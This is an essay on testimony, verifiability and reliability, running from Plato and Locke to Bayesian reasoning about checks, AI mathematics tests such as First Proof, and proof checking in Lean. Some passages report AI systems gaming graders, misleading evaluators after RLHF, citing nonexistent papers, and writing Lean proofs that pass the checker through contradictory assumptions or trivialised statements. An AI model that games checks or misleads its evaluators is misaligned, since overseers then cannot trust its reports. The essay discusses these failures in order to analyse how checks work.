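# Verifiability and Reliability as Grounds for Knowledge When a Claim Cannot Be Checked Directly

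## Two ways to secure a belief one cannot check oneself

People hold many beliefs only because somebody told them so, and they have no practical way to check most of these beliefs themselves. The epistemology of testimony is the part of the theory of knowledge that deals with such beliefs. Testimony here means a source's say-so, offered as a reason to believe something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it occurs whenever one person tells another something. Instruments and AI systems raise much the same problem, since people often accept their output without being able to test it.

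A radiologist tells a patient that her chest scan shows a small nodule in the left lung. The patient has seen the image but can make out only grey blotches. She can still ask whether anyone can test the claim, for instance with a second reading, a repeat scan or a biopsy. She can also ask whether the radiologist is reliable about such things and candid with patients. A good answer to either question gives her some ground for belief, and she can have one without the other. For example, a careless stranger may tell her something that is easy to test, while an excellent and candid doctor may tell her something that nobody can test, such as that the nodule would have killed her in ten years if the surgeon had left it in.

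### What counts as verifiable

The radiologist is the source of a claim, which is a statement put forward as true. A check is a test of a claim whose result does not depend on the source's word. A reading by a colleague who has not seen the radiologist's report is a check, but asking her whether she is sure is not. A claim is verifiable if someone other than the source can check it in practice.

Requiring that a claim be verifiable in practice excludes many claims that are verifiable only in principle. Suppose the radiologist adds that the nodule was already there five years ago. A scan at the time would have confirmed or refuted this, but if nobody took one, that possibility doesn't help the patient now. Cost, lack of skill and lack of access to the data can prevent a check as effectively as the passing of time. A claim can therefore stop being verifiable in practice when a hospital deletes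 its archive, or become verifiable when it buys a better scanner.

It also matters who can do the checking. The patient cannot check the claim about the nodule, but a second radiologist can. The second radiologist's verdict reaches the patient as more testimony, so she now relies on two people's word instead of one's. That is an improvement if the second radiologist did not simply copy the first. Even a claim that everyone could verify has passed no test until someone checks it.

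The logical positivists, a school of philosophers active from the 1920s, used verifiability to test whether a sentence has any factual meaning. Here the sentence's meaning is not in doubt, and verifiability matters only as a ground for knowing that it is true.

### Honest, competent, both or neither

The patient's other question, about the source, combines several distinct properties. Reliability is the share of claims produced by a source or method, in a stated range of circumstances, that are true. The range has to be stated because a radiologist may be right about nearly every chest scan but few scans of the inner ear. The usual evidence of reliability is a track record, the results of past checks on the same source. Competence is the tendency to hold true beliefs on the subject in question. Sincerity is saying, on a given occasion, what one believes. Honesty is the lasting disposition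 to be sincere and not to mislead.

Aristotle already distinguished most of these in *Rhetoric 2*, the second book of his treatise on persuasion, where he traces false statements and bad advice to three causes, which may act together. Some speakers lack good sense and form a false opinion. Others form a true opinion but, being bad men, do not say what they think. Still others are sensible and upright but have no goodwill towards their hearers, and so may fail to recommend the course they know to be best. Honesty has to cover more than sincerity because a speaker of this last kind can fail his hearers while believing everything he says. For example, a radiologist can be sincere in every sentence of a report that mentions a healed rib but omits a nodule she saw.

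A person can be sincere without being competent, and vice versa. A radiologist who reads chest scans well and honestly reports what she sees is both. Most, but not all, of her claims about nodules will be true, because competence is only a tendency to get things right.

A trainee who mistakes a blood vessel seen end-on for a nodule, and reports a nodule, is sincere but not yet competent. Although her report is false, it isn't a lie. Augustine likewise argues in *On Lying* that someone who says something false while believing it true is not a liar (the Logic Museum has the text in Latin and English).

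A physician might know a nodule is cancer but tell the patient it is an old scar, to spare her a bad month. He is competent but insincere. His skill does not help her, and an assessment of that skill would not expose the lie.

A speaker who is both insincere and mistaken may end up telling the truth, as happens in Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall." Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner, sends his captors to a cemetery to look for his comrade Ramón Gris, who he believes is hiding somewhere else. As the blog Skeptophilia retells the ending, Gris had grown afraid of betrayal, left the friend's house where he was safe, and gone to the cemetery, where the captors found him and shot him. Ibbieta meant to deceive them, but because he was wrong about where Gris was, what he told them was true.

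Ibbieta did not lie by the dictionary definition, which requires a false statement made with the intention to deceive. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds this definition too narrow because it requires falsity. The most widely accepted definition, according to the same entry, requires only that the speaker disbelieve the statement and intend someone else to believe it, and by that standard Ibbieta lied. Augustine would have agreed, since he places the liar's fault in the desire to deceive and counts as a liar anyone who states a truth he takes for a falsehood. Augustine adds that a hearer who believes such a liar is deceived only about what the liar thinks, not about the matter itself.

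A source's honesty does not settle whether a particular claim is true, so a single true claim shows little about the person who made it. Ibbieta's captors got a true answer from him, but they would still have been foolish to take his word a second time. This is why reliability is the share of a source's claims that are true over many claims, and cannot be judged from one.

Not every source has all of these traits. A thermometer can be accurate or inaccurate, but it has no beliefs and so cannot be sincere. It is an open question whether AI systems have anything like beliefs that their statements could match. Many of these systems are also opaque, meaning that their users cannot follow the steps that led to the output.

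### Putting a number on evidence

Checks and testimony both bear on how confident a hearer should be, and Bayesian updating puts the two on one scale. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance for the claim against nine chances against it, a probability of 1 in 10. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

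Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten patients like her has a nodule, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and that the radiologist reports a nodule in 90% of patients who have one and 5% of those who do not. A report of a nodule is then 18 times as likely if the patient has one (90 divided by 5). Multiplying the prior odds by 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the patient should now think it about 67% likely that she has a nodule. Had the radiologist reported a clear scan, the multiplier would have been roughly 0.1 (10 divided by 95), and the probability would have dropped from 10% to just over 1%.

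Many people expect a figure higher than 67% from such a good radiologist. Counting all her reports on such patients, including clear scans, she is right 94.5% of the time. But most of the patients have no nodule, and she wrongly reports one in 5% of them. These false reports make up a third of all her reports of a nodule. If only one patient in a hundred has a nodule, the odds that her report of one is correct are 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%, although about 95% of her reports overall are still true. So one can learn little from a reliability figure without knowing which claims it covers and how common the thing reported is.

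Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio depends on what the hearer has already learned. If a second radiologist with the same error rates reads the scan herself, and her errors are independent of her colleague's, her agreement raises the odds from 2 to 1 up to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If she copies the first report, she will agree whether or not there is a nodule, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

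Locke weighed the same things, though without such a formula, in *Of Probability*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He names two grounds for believing what one does not know for certain: how well the matter fits one's own experience, and the testimony of others. For testimony, he lists the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the account, and any testimony to the contrary. He lists integrity and skill separately, much as honesty and competence are separated above.

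His best-known example shows the effect of a very low prior. A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then, because he took him for a sober and fair man, but "now I am sure you lie". The king was wrong, but it is hard to call him unreasonable, since nothing in his experience resembled ice and he found it likelier that an honest man had told one lie. Anyone could have checked the claim by spending a cold winter in Holland, but that did not help the king judge it from Siam.

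### Why Plato and Locke ranked testimony low

The king's position is a common one. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's list of things that most people believe without having observed them: many have never seen a birth, and most have not examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world, or made the observations showing that the lights in the sky are distant bodies. According to the same entry, hearers in ordinary conversation cannot seriously test a speaker's reliability or sincerity, and in everyday matters they accept what they hear anyway. But the entry adds that a hearer who cannot check may still have evidence that the speaker or the setting deserves trust.

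Plato thought that a belief acquired in this way was not knowledge, even when true. His argument comes in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates finally rejects the proposal that knowledge is simply true judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates the dialogue to about 369 BC. In the English text at Perseus, a digital library, Socrates considers judges who must decide whether a robbery or an assault took place. Only someone who saw the event can know what happened. The judges rely on hearsay, but a good speaker may bring them to the correct verdict. They are then "rightly persuaded" and hold a true opinion without knowing, so true opinion and knowledge cannot be the same thing.

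Socrates also says that no speaker could teach the judges the truth in the short time that the court's water-clock allows. This suggests that a longer hearing with more questions might give them knowledge, but no hearing could do so if only an eyewitness can know, as the rest of the passage implies. Tamer Nawar, who defends the passage, reports that commentators often find a gross inconsistency in it. The patient could come to know about the nodule by questioning her doctors for long enough if time is the only obstacle, but not if she had to see it herself.

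Locke's example comes from mathematics, where nobody needs to have witnessed anything. One man knows that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because he follows the proof and sees how each step connects with the next. Another accepts the result without following the proof, because a reputable mathematician affirms it. For Locke, the second man has only probability, because his belief rests on the mathematician's habit of speaking truly rather than on the proof. Locke is harsher earlier in the *Essay*, where he writes that other men's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even if they happen to be true. He compares such borrowed learning to fairy-money, which was gold in the hand that gave it but turns to leaves and dust when one tries to use it.

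This is partly right, since the man who followed the proof can notice a slip in it or adapt it to another figure, unlike the man who took the mathematician's word. But it limits what people may rely on less than it seems to. Locke concedes that knowledge in his strict sense is very narrow, and that some merely probable beliefs are so close to certain that people act on them as firmly as if they had a demonstration. Today's encyclopedias have dropped the strict usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on testimony describes it as an indispensable source of knowledge, though philosophers still dispute whether a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker or may trust until a reason for doubt turns up.

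Plato and Locke both require the believer to see the truth for himself. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman dropped this requirement and defined a justified belief as one that results from a reliable cognitive process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman declined to say exactly how reliable it must be, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was itself vague on this point. Reasoning and memory start from beliefs a person already has, and they cannot be expected to turn false beliefs into true ones. Goldman therefore requires only that they mostly produce true beliefs when they start from true ones, and that the starting beliefs also be justified.

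According to the view now called process reliabilism, the believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. Critics have objected to this claim. If the view is right, the patient who believes her radiologist may be justified without being able to say why, provided that her way of deciding whom to believe leads her mostly to truths.

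## What a check establishes and what it relies on

A check can fail a true claim or pass a false one, so describing its accuracy takes two rates, the chance *t* that a true claim passes and the chance *f* that a false claim passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, t/f.

Suppose that 98% of true claims pass the check (t = 0.98), that 10% of false claims pass (f = 0.10), and that the hearer initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. A pass multiplies the odds by 9.8, which raises the probability to about 91%. A failure would move the hearer further, to about 2%, because only 2% of true claims fail, compared with 90% of false ones.

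Lowering f, the rate at which the check passes false claims, offers almost all the possible improvement in how informative a pass is. If the check never failed a true claim, a pass would still leave the hearer at about 91%, whereas halving f to 0.05 would take him to 95%. A check that passes true and false claims at the same rate is useless, however strict it looks. For example, if an examiner fails 70% of true claims and 70% of false ones, his verdict gives no information about whether a claim is true.

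### Searching for what passes

These figures assume that the source submits one claim and accepts the result. Suppose instead that a man is suing his employer over lung damage he does not have. He sends his scan to 20 radiologists, each with a 10% chance of wrongly reporting damage, and shows the court one report that supports him. The chance that at least one radiologist wrongly reports damage is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A man with real damage would almost always get such a report, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance of damage should raise that estimate only to about 53%.

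Each radiologist is as accurate as before, but the judge sees only one report, and if he doesn't know about the other 19 he will put the probability of the claim at 91%. The same arithmetic applies when a grader reads 20 versions of a bad argument and the author keeps one that passes. The harm done by the search depends heavily on f, as the following figures show for a starting probability of 50% and a t of 0.98.

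| Attempts allowed | False claim passes, f = 10% | Probability after a pass | False claim passes, f = 0.1% | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 2% | 98% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 5% | 95% |

A check with a very low f can withstand a lot of searching, which is much of the appeal of proofs that a computer checks step by step.

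The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 radiologists learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, asking all of them leaves the man's chance near 10%. But a source that learns from each rejection can do better than 88%, because once it finds an error that the grader reliably overlooks, it can use that error every time.

Developers of AI systems run searches of this kind on a vast scale. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Wrong answers that the grader cannot tell from correct ones also score well, so training reinforces them too. Training may still make the model right more often, which raises the hearer's starting odds. But it also raises f for anyone who then judges the model's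 answers in much the way the grader did.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people approve of. In their experiments, RLHF made the models no better at the tasks, but evaluators working under time pressure accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

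In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) expects similar trouble in his own field. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and argues that generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it measures. He also complains that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts a success took. Without that number, a reader cannot tell which row of the table applies.

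In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results produced by a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and claimed full or partial solutions to 372. This is more disclosure than usual, but only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers cannot tell how much searching went into each of the others.

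### The First Proof experiments

In February 2026, the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tested AI systems on ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). Each question had a known proof of roughly five pages or less, but nobody had published the solutions. The group posted the answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the key about a week later.

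Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that AI systems had produced confident proofs for all ten questions, two of them correct. The organisers' account differs slightly. They put the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and commented on the best answers they got, of which only those to questions 9 and 10 were right. On question 6, ChatGPT replied that it could not answer and offered a weaker result, which was correct. Gemini claimed a proof but was vague about how to finish it. So the report of confident proofs for all ten is true, at most, of the two systems taken together.

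Many of the wrong answers had errors that a non-specialist would be unlikely to notice. For question 1, ChatGPT cited a note on the author's website for a detailed proof, but the note contained only a short sketch. For question 3, the systems used a method that works for any probability distribution and relies on the formula that the question had ruled out. One answer to question 5 credited the result to a paper that does not exist. Abouzaid found the error in an answer to question 8 only after reading it carefully. The proof required non-overlapping neighbourhoods of a surface's edges and corners, but these must overlap because every edge ends at a corner.

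If nearly every answer comes with a confident write-up, then t and f for confidence are both close to 1, and confidence barely changes the odds. Ten questions and two systems are too few to establish the rates, but the organisers saw the same pattern in the public's submissions. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that a model comes up with a solution 90% of the time and sounds confident about it (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

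Polished writing used to be better evidence that a proof was correct. Tao told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." Judging a proof by its prose was easy and had a tolerable f, because a person who could write a convincing proof could usually find a correct one, but a language model can write well whether or not the mathematics is right.

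OpenAI also tried the ten problems, using an internal model and some feedback from human experts. According to Scientific American, the company believed that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that even the organisers, who are experts, found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet.

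For the second round, in June, the organisers therefore ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave each of four systems one attempt at ten new problems, with no human help. Thirty referees graded the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. A referee could pass a solution with a gap if he was sure that any competent specialist could fill it and that nobody would need to review the repair.

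The referees also noticed that the solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or papers that did not contain the result. So the signal Tao describes partly remains, at least for a reader who knows which steps should be hard.

In the third round, in October, the organisers began giving wrong answers negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. The results were much better than in February. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that calls several AI models many times and checks their work, solved nine of ten problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other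 five right. If Siege had submitted wrong proofs for the five it declined, 30% of its proofs would have been correct instead of 60%.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* also describes a much weaker way of grading, in which a second language model compared the results of the paper's own system on the October problems with the published answers. The paper states that these grades compare statements and do not review proofs. A bad proof can reach a correct answer, and on a yes-or-no question a random guess is right half the time. A check like this may have a low f for the claim that the answer is right and a high f for the claim that the proof is right.

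### Relying on whoever did the checking

Most people who read about First Proof cannot follow any of the proofs. They learn the referees' judgments from the organisers, so they depend on the competence and honesty of both groups.

The two-rate model can include this dependence. Suppose that a referee skips the work in one case out of ten and reports a pass anyway. With the original check, t hardly changes, but f rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and a reported pass raises a hearer's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 84% instead of 91%. If the same referee had a perfect check, which passes every true claim and no false ones, he would still pass the tenth of false claims that he never examines, and a reported pass would raise the hearer's confidence only to 91%. Beyond a certain point, improving the check helps less than having a more conscientious referee. Random re-checks can make skipping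 riskier for the referee, but they also depend on someone to carry them out.

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that nearly all modern knowledge involves dependence of this kind. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), he argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any of the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that an expert has that evidence. She may be unable to follow the evidence even if she sees it. In that case, Hardwig says, it is more rational for her to defer to the expert than to think the matter through alone, which would probably lead her to a worse-founded belief.

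Experts also rely on other people for evidence. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The experimenters divided the data among several groups, and no author had the time or the range of skills to do the whole experiment, so each relied on colleagues for most of the evidence behind their joint result. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the team knows the result although no member does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that mathematics also has papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole.

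In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig goes further and claims that trust is in one sense more basic than data or argument, because most of the data and arguments a scientist uses reach him only through people he trusts. Those people must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and have a fair idea of the limits of their competence. Hardwig argues that peer review and replication don't remove the need to trust scientists' character, because reviewers normally take the reported data as given, scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments, and such safeguards work only if the people who run them are trustworthy.

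He is right that institutions need trustworthy people, but institutions can affect how much trust a reader needs. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. Abouzaid and colleagues state that none of this money pays the editors, which a reader has to take on trust. The grades require less trust because the organisers publish the AI solutions alongside the referee reports, so any specialist who thinks a grade is wrong can say where.

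### Boyle's witnesses

*Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of Robert Boyle's experiments around 1660, describes an early attempt to win the trust of distant readers. Boyle pumped the air out of a glass vessel and observed what happened to the things inside, such as a burning candle or a column of mercury. Few people could repeat this work. The pump was expensive and leaked, and according to Shapin and Schaffer, nobody managed to build a working one from the written description alone.

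So Boyle performed experiments in front of witnesses, some of whom he named, and described them in enough detail for everyone else to picture them. He included engravings of the apparatus and reported trials that had failed. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing. The failed trials matter for the same reason as the 19 missing radiologists' reports. They give readers less reason to suspect that Boyle kept only the trials that worked, though readers still have only his word that the list is complete.

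The witnesses were mostly gentlemen, and contemporaries treated their rank as a reason to believe them. Rank is weak evidence of honesty and hardly any evidence of skill with an air pump. Thomas Hobbes, Boyle's chief critic in the book, objected that the experiments were less public than Boyle's circle claimed, because the Royal Society chose who could attend.

A dispute with the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens raised a harder problem. Huygens built his own pump and found that water stayed up in a tube after he had removed its dissolved air, although it should have fallen according to Boyle's theory. Boyle suspected a leak in Huygens's pump, while Huygens took the result as a sign that his pump was unusually good. To find out whether a pump worked, they had to know what result a working pump would give, and they had no independent way to know this. The English accepted the effect only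 after Huygens came to London in 1663 and they produced it with a pump there.

### Who checks the checker?

The patient with the nodule faces a version of Boyle's problem. The value of a second reading depends on t and f, and she cannot measure either. Researchers may have estimated them by comparing radiologists' reports with biopsies, but a pathologist had to read the biopsies, and the pathologist has error rates too. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* gives an everyday example of the same regress. Its author believes that a bottle in his refrigerator holds vinegar, but he cannot verify this entirely by himself. To trace the contents back to the factory, he would need other people's records of how the vinegar was made and shipped. If he smelled and tasted it, he would be comparing it with other bottles that somebody else had labelled.

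Somebody may still know what is in the bottle despite the regress. If Goldman is right, a reliable chain justifies a hearer's belief even if she does not follow it to its end. She still has a practical reason to prefer short chains. If each person has a 95% chance of passing a claim on correctly, it arrives intact 95% of the time through one person, but only about 77% of the time through five. When a claim can be checked publicly, the hearer may know somebody who can test it, and can then skip most of the chain.

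Open checking also gives strangers a chance to find a mistake. If ten people examine a false claim and each has an independent 20% chance of finding and reporting the flaw, it goes unreported only about 11% of the time. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, and newspapers announced that he had solved the problem. According to Live Science, a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair.

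These benefits depend on somebody doing the checking. Tao notes that a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has volunteered to verify. Anyone may check these proofs, but a reader who assumes that somebody has done so is relying on a check that may not have happened. OpenAI's October results have had more attention. Within days of the release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals are some evidence that people are reading the proofs. A person who cannot read them still has to trust that the readers are competent and would report any other mistakes they found.

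## Proofs that only a computer can check

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer checked the arrangements and found that a map containing any of them could be coloured with four colours if every smaller map could, so no map needs five. These checks took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat them by hand.

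The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means going through it and seeing that each step holds. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because a machine had run a program and reported success, which Tymoczko regarded as the result of an experiment. If he was right, people know the theorem in much the way they know a result in physics. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose admirers accept a theorem because he says he has verified it. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable than Simon's admirers have that he is.

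Tymoczko's comparison of the computer to Simon is a little unfair, because someone who distrusts Appel and Haken's program can write a different one and run it on a different machine, whereas Simon's admirers have only his word. Long proofs on paper also depend partly on experience, since a reader who reaches page 200 has to trust her memory of page 3. But Tymoczko was right that nobody had followed the whole of Appel and Haken's argument.

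In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked for about four years and then reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The journal still published it in 2005.

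Hales had meanwhile begun to formalise the proof, which means writing out every step so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. He recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that this took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines of code. His original programs had only done calculations, so the referees had to judge whether a programming mistake could have spoiled the result. In the formal version, the computer checks the reasoning as well, so a reader needs to trust only the program that applies the rules.

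AI systems have since made formalising much faster. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles proved in the 1990s, in 13 million lines of code. According to Hales, this took 11 days. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so confidence in the proof now depends almost entirely on what the checking program does.

### How Lean checks a proof

Anthropic wrote its proof in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A proof assistant is a program that checks each logical step of a proof written in its own formal language.

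The user writes a statement in code, followed by its proof, also in code. *The Math Is Haunted*, from overreacted, gives a beginner's example, the theorem that 2 = 2. One short command telling Lean that the two sides are identical completes the proof. A user who has not yet found a proof can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will process the file but warn that the proof is missing.

Longer proofs use more powerful commands and cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 of them. Lean translates each proof into a proof term, a fully explicit record of the inferences, and passes the term to the kernel. The kernel is a small program that implements the rules of Lean's logic and little else. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as other programming languages check that a value is a number and not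 a piece of text.

The kernel accepts a theorem only if it follows by these rules from the axioms, the statements that Lean assumes without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a mathematician choose an element from any non-empty collection. The third applies when she builds a new structure by treating certain objects as equivalent, and it makes those objects equal in that structure. A simple command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a "sorry" anywhere in the proof appears in the list.

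Nobody has to trust the program that translates the user's commands, because the kernel should reject a bad translation. De Moura calls that program untrusted by design in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The honesty and competence of the proof's author don't matter either. If the kernel is correct, it never accepts a false theorem, however many attempts are made, so a proof that a language model found on its thousandth attempt is as good as one by a famous mathematician.

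All this assumes that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. Mathematicians usually work in set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into a slightly stronger set theory. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore has little extra reason to worry about Lean's rules.

### Buzzard's four questions

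Kevin Buzzard wrote *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, to explain how much that phrase is worth when an AI system has written the code. He recommends asking four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the correct version, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard defines `FermatsLastTheorem` in Lean as the statement that `a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The definition compiles and looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

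Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone repairs the definition by requiring a, b and c to be positive, and also adds the condition that a is smaller than c, which is harmless because it holds for any solution. If they type `c < a` by accident, the theorem becomes trivial, since aⁿ alone is bigger than cⁿ. Lean will accept a proof of a few lines, and the file will contain a verified theorem called `FermatsLastTheorem`.

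Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum about a related trick, in which an AI-written proof puts contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepts such a proof, although it shows nothing of interest.

A Lean expert could spot these mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are very long. Mathlib does not yet contain all the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to Xena, a recent attempt to state the conjecture, without proving it, relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

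Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was public, but few people could check it in practice. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file can contain programs, and one written by an AI might in theory delete his files.

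Code that compiles may still prove something other than the statement a reader was shown. For example, a file deep in the library could redefine a familiar name. The remedy is to write the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, then use a tool called comparator to compare it with the theorem the code proves.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he believed was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

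HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) pointed out that day that the files' existence did not show that they proved the intended claim.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Buzzard's questions as their criteria. They had little trouble with the statement because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one.

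Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and all got the same export file, a plain record of the complete proof. The communities wrote a separate file that only stated the hypothesis. Two tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

To guard against a flaw in Lean, they ran the export file through the official kernel and several other checkers. They used the export because it cannot run programs, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

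Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a detailed record of his checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that every file compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include a more general version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions. According to HeadTopics, con-leche accepted the proof in a little over three minutes, and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it in about 28. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its limit on the number of steps in five files, but passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

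Most people did not run the checkers, so they have to take all this on testimony, though doing so requires very little trust. Dozens of people ran the checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can do it again. If the reports were false, many strangers would have to have lied or made the same mistake, and one sceptic with a powerful machine could expose them.

Nobody yet fully understands the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". For now everyone, including Alpöge, is more like Locke's man who took a theorem on a mathematician's word than the one who followed the proof. They know the theorem is true but cannot yet explain why, or say which of the proof's methods would work on other problems.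 Rubinstein has drafted an explanation for other mathematicians, and Alpöge plans to write a readable account.

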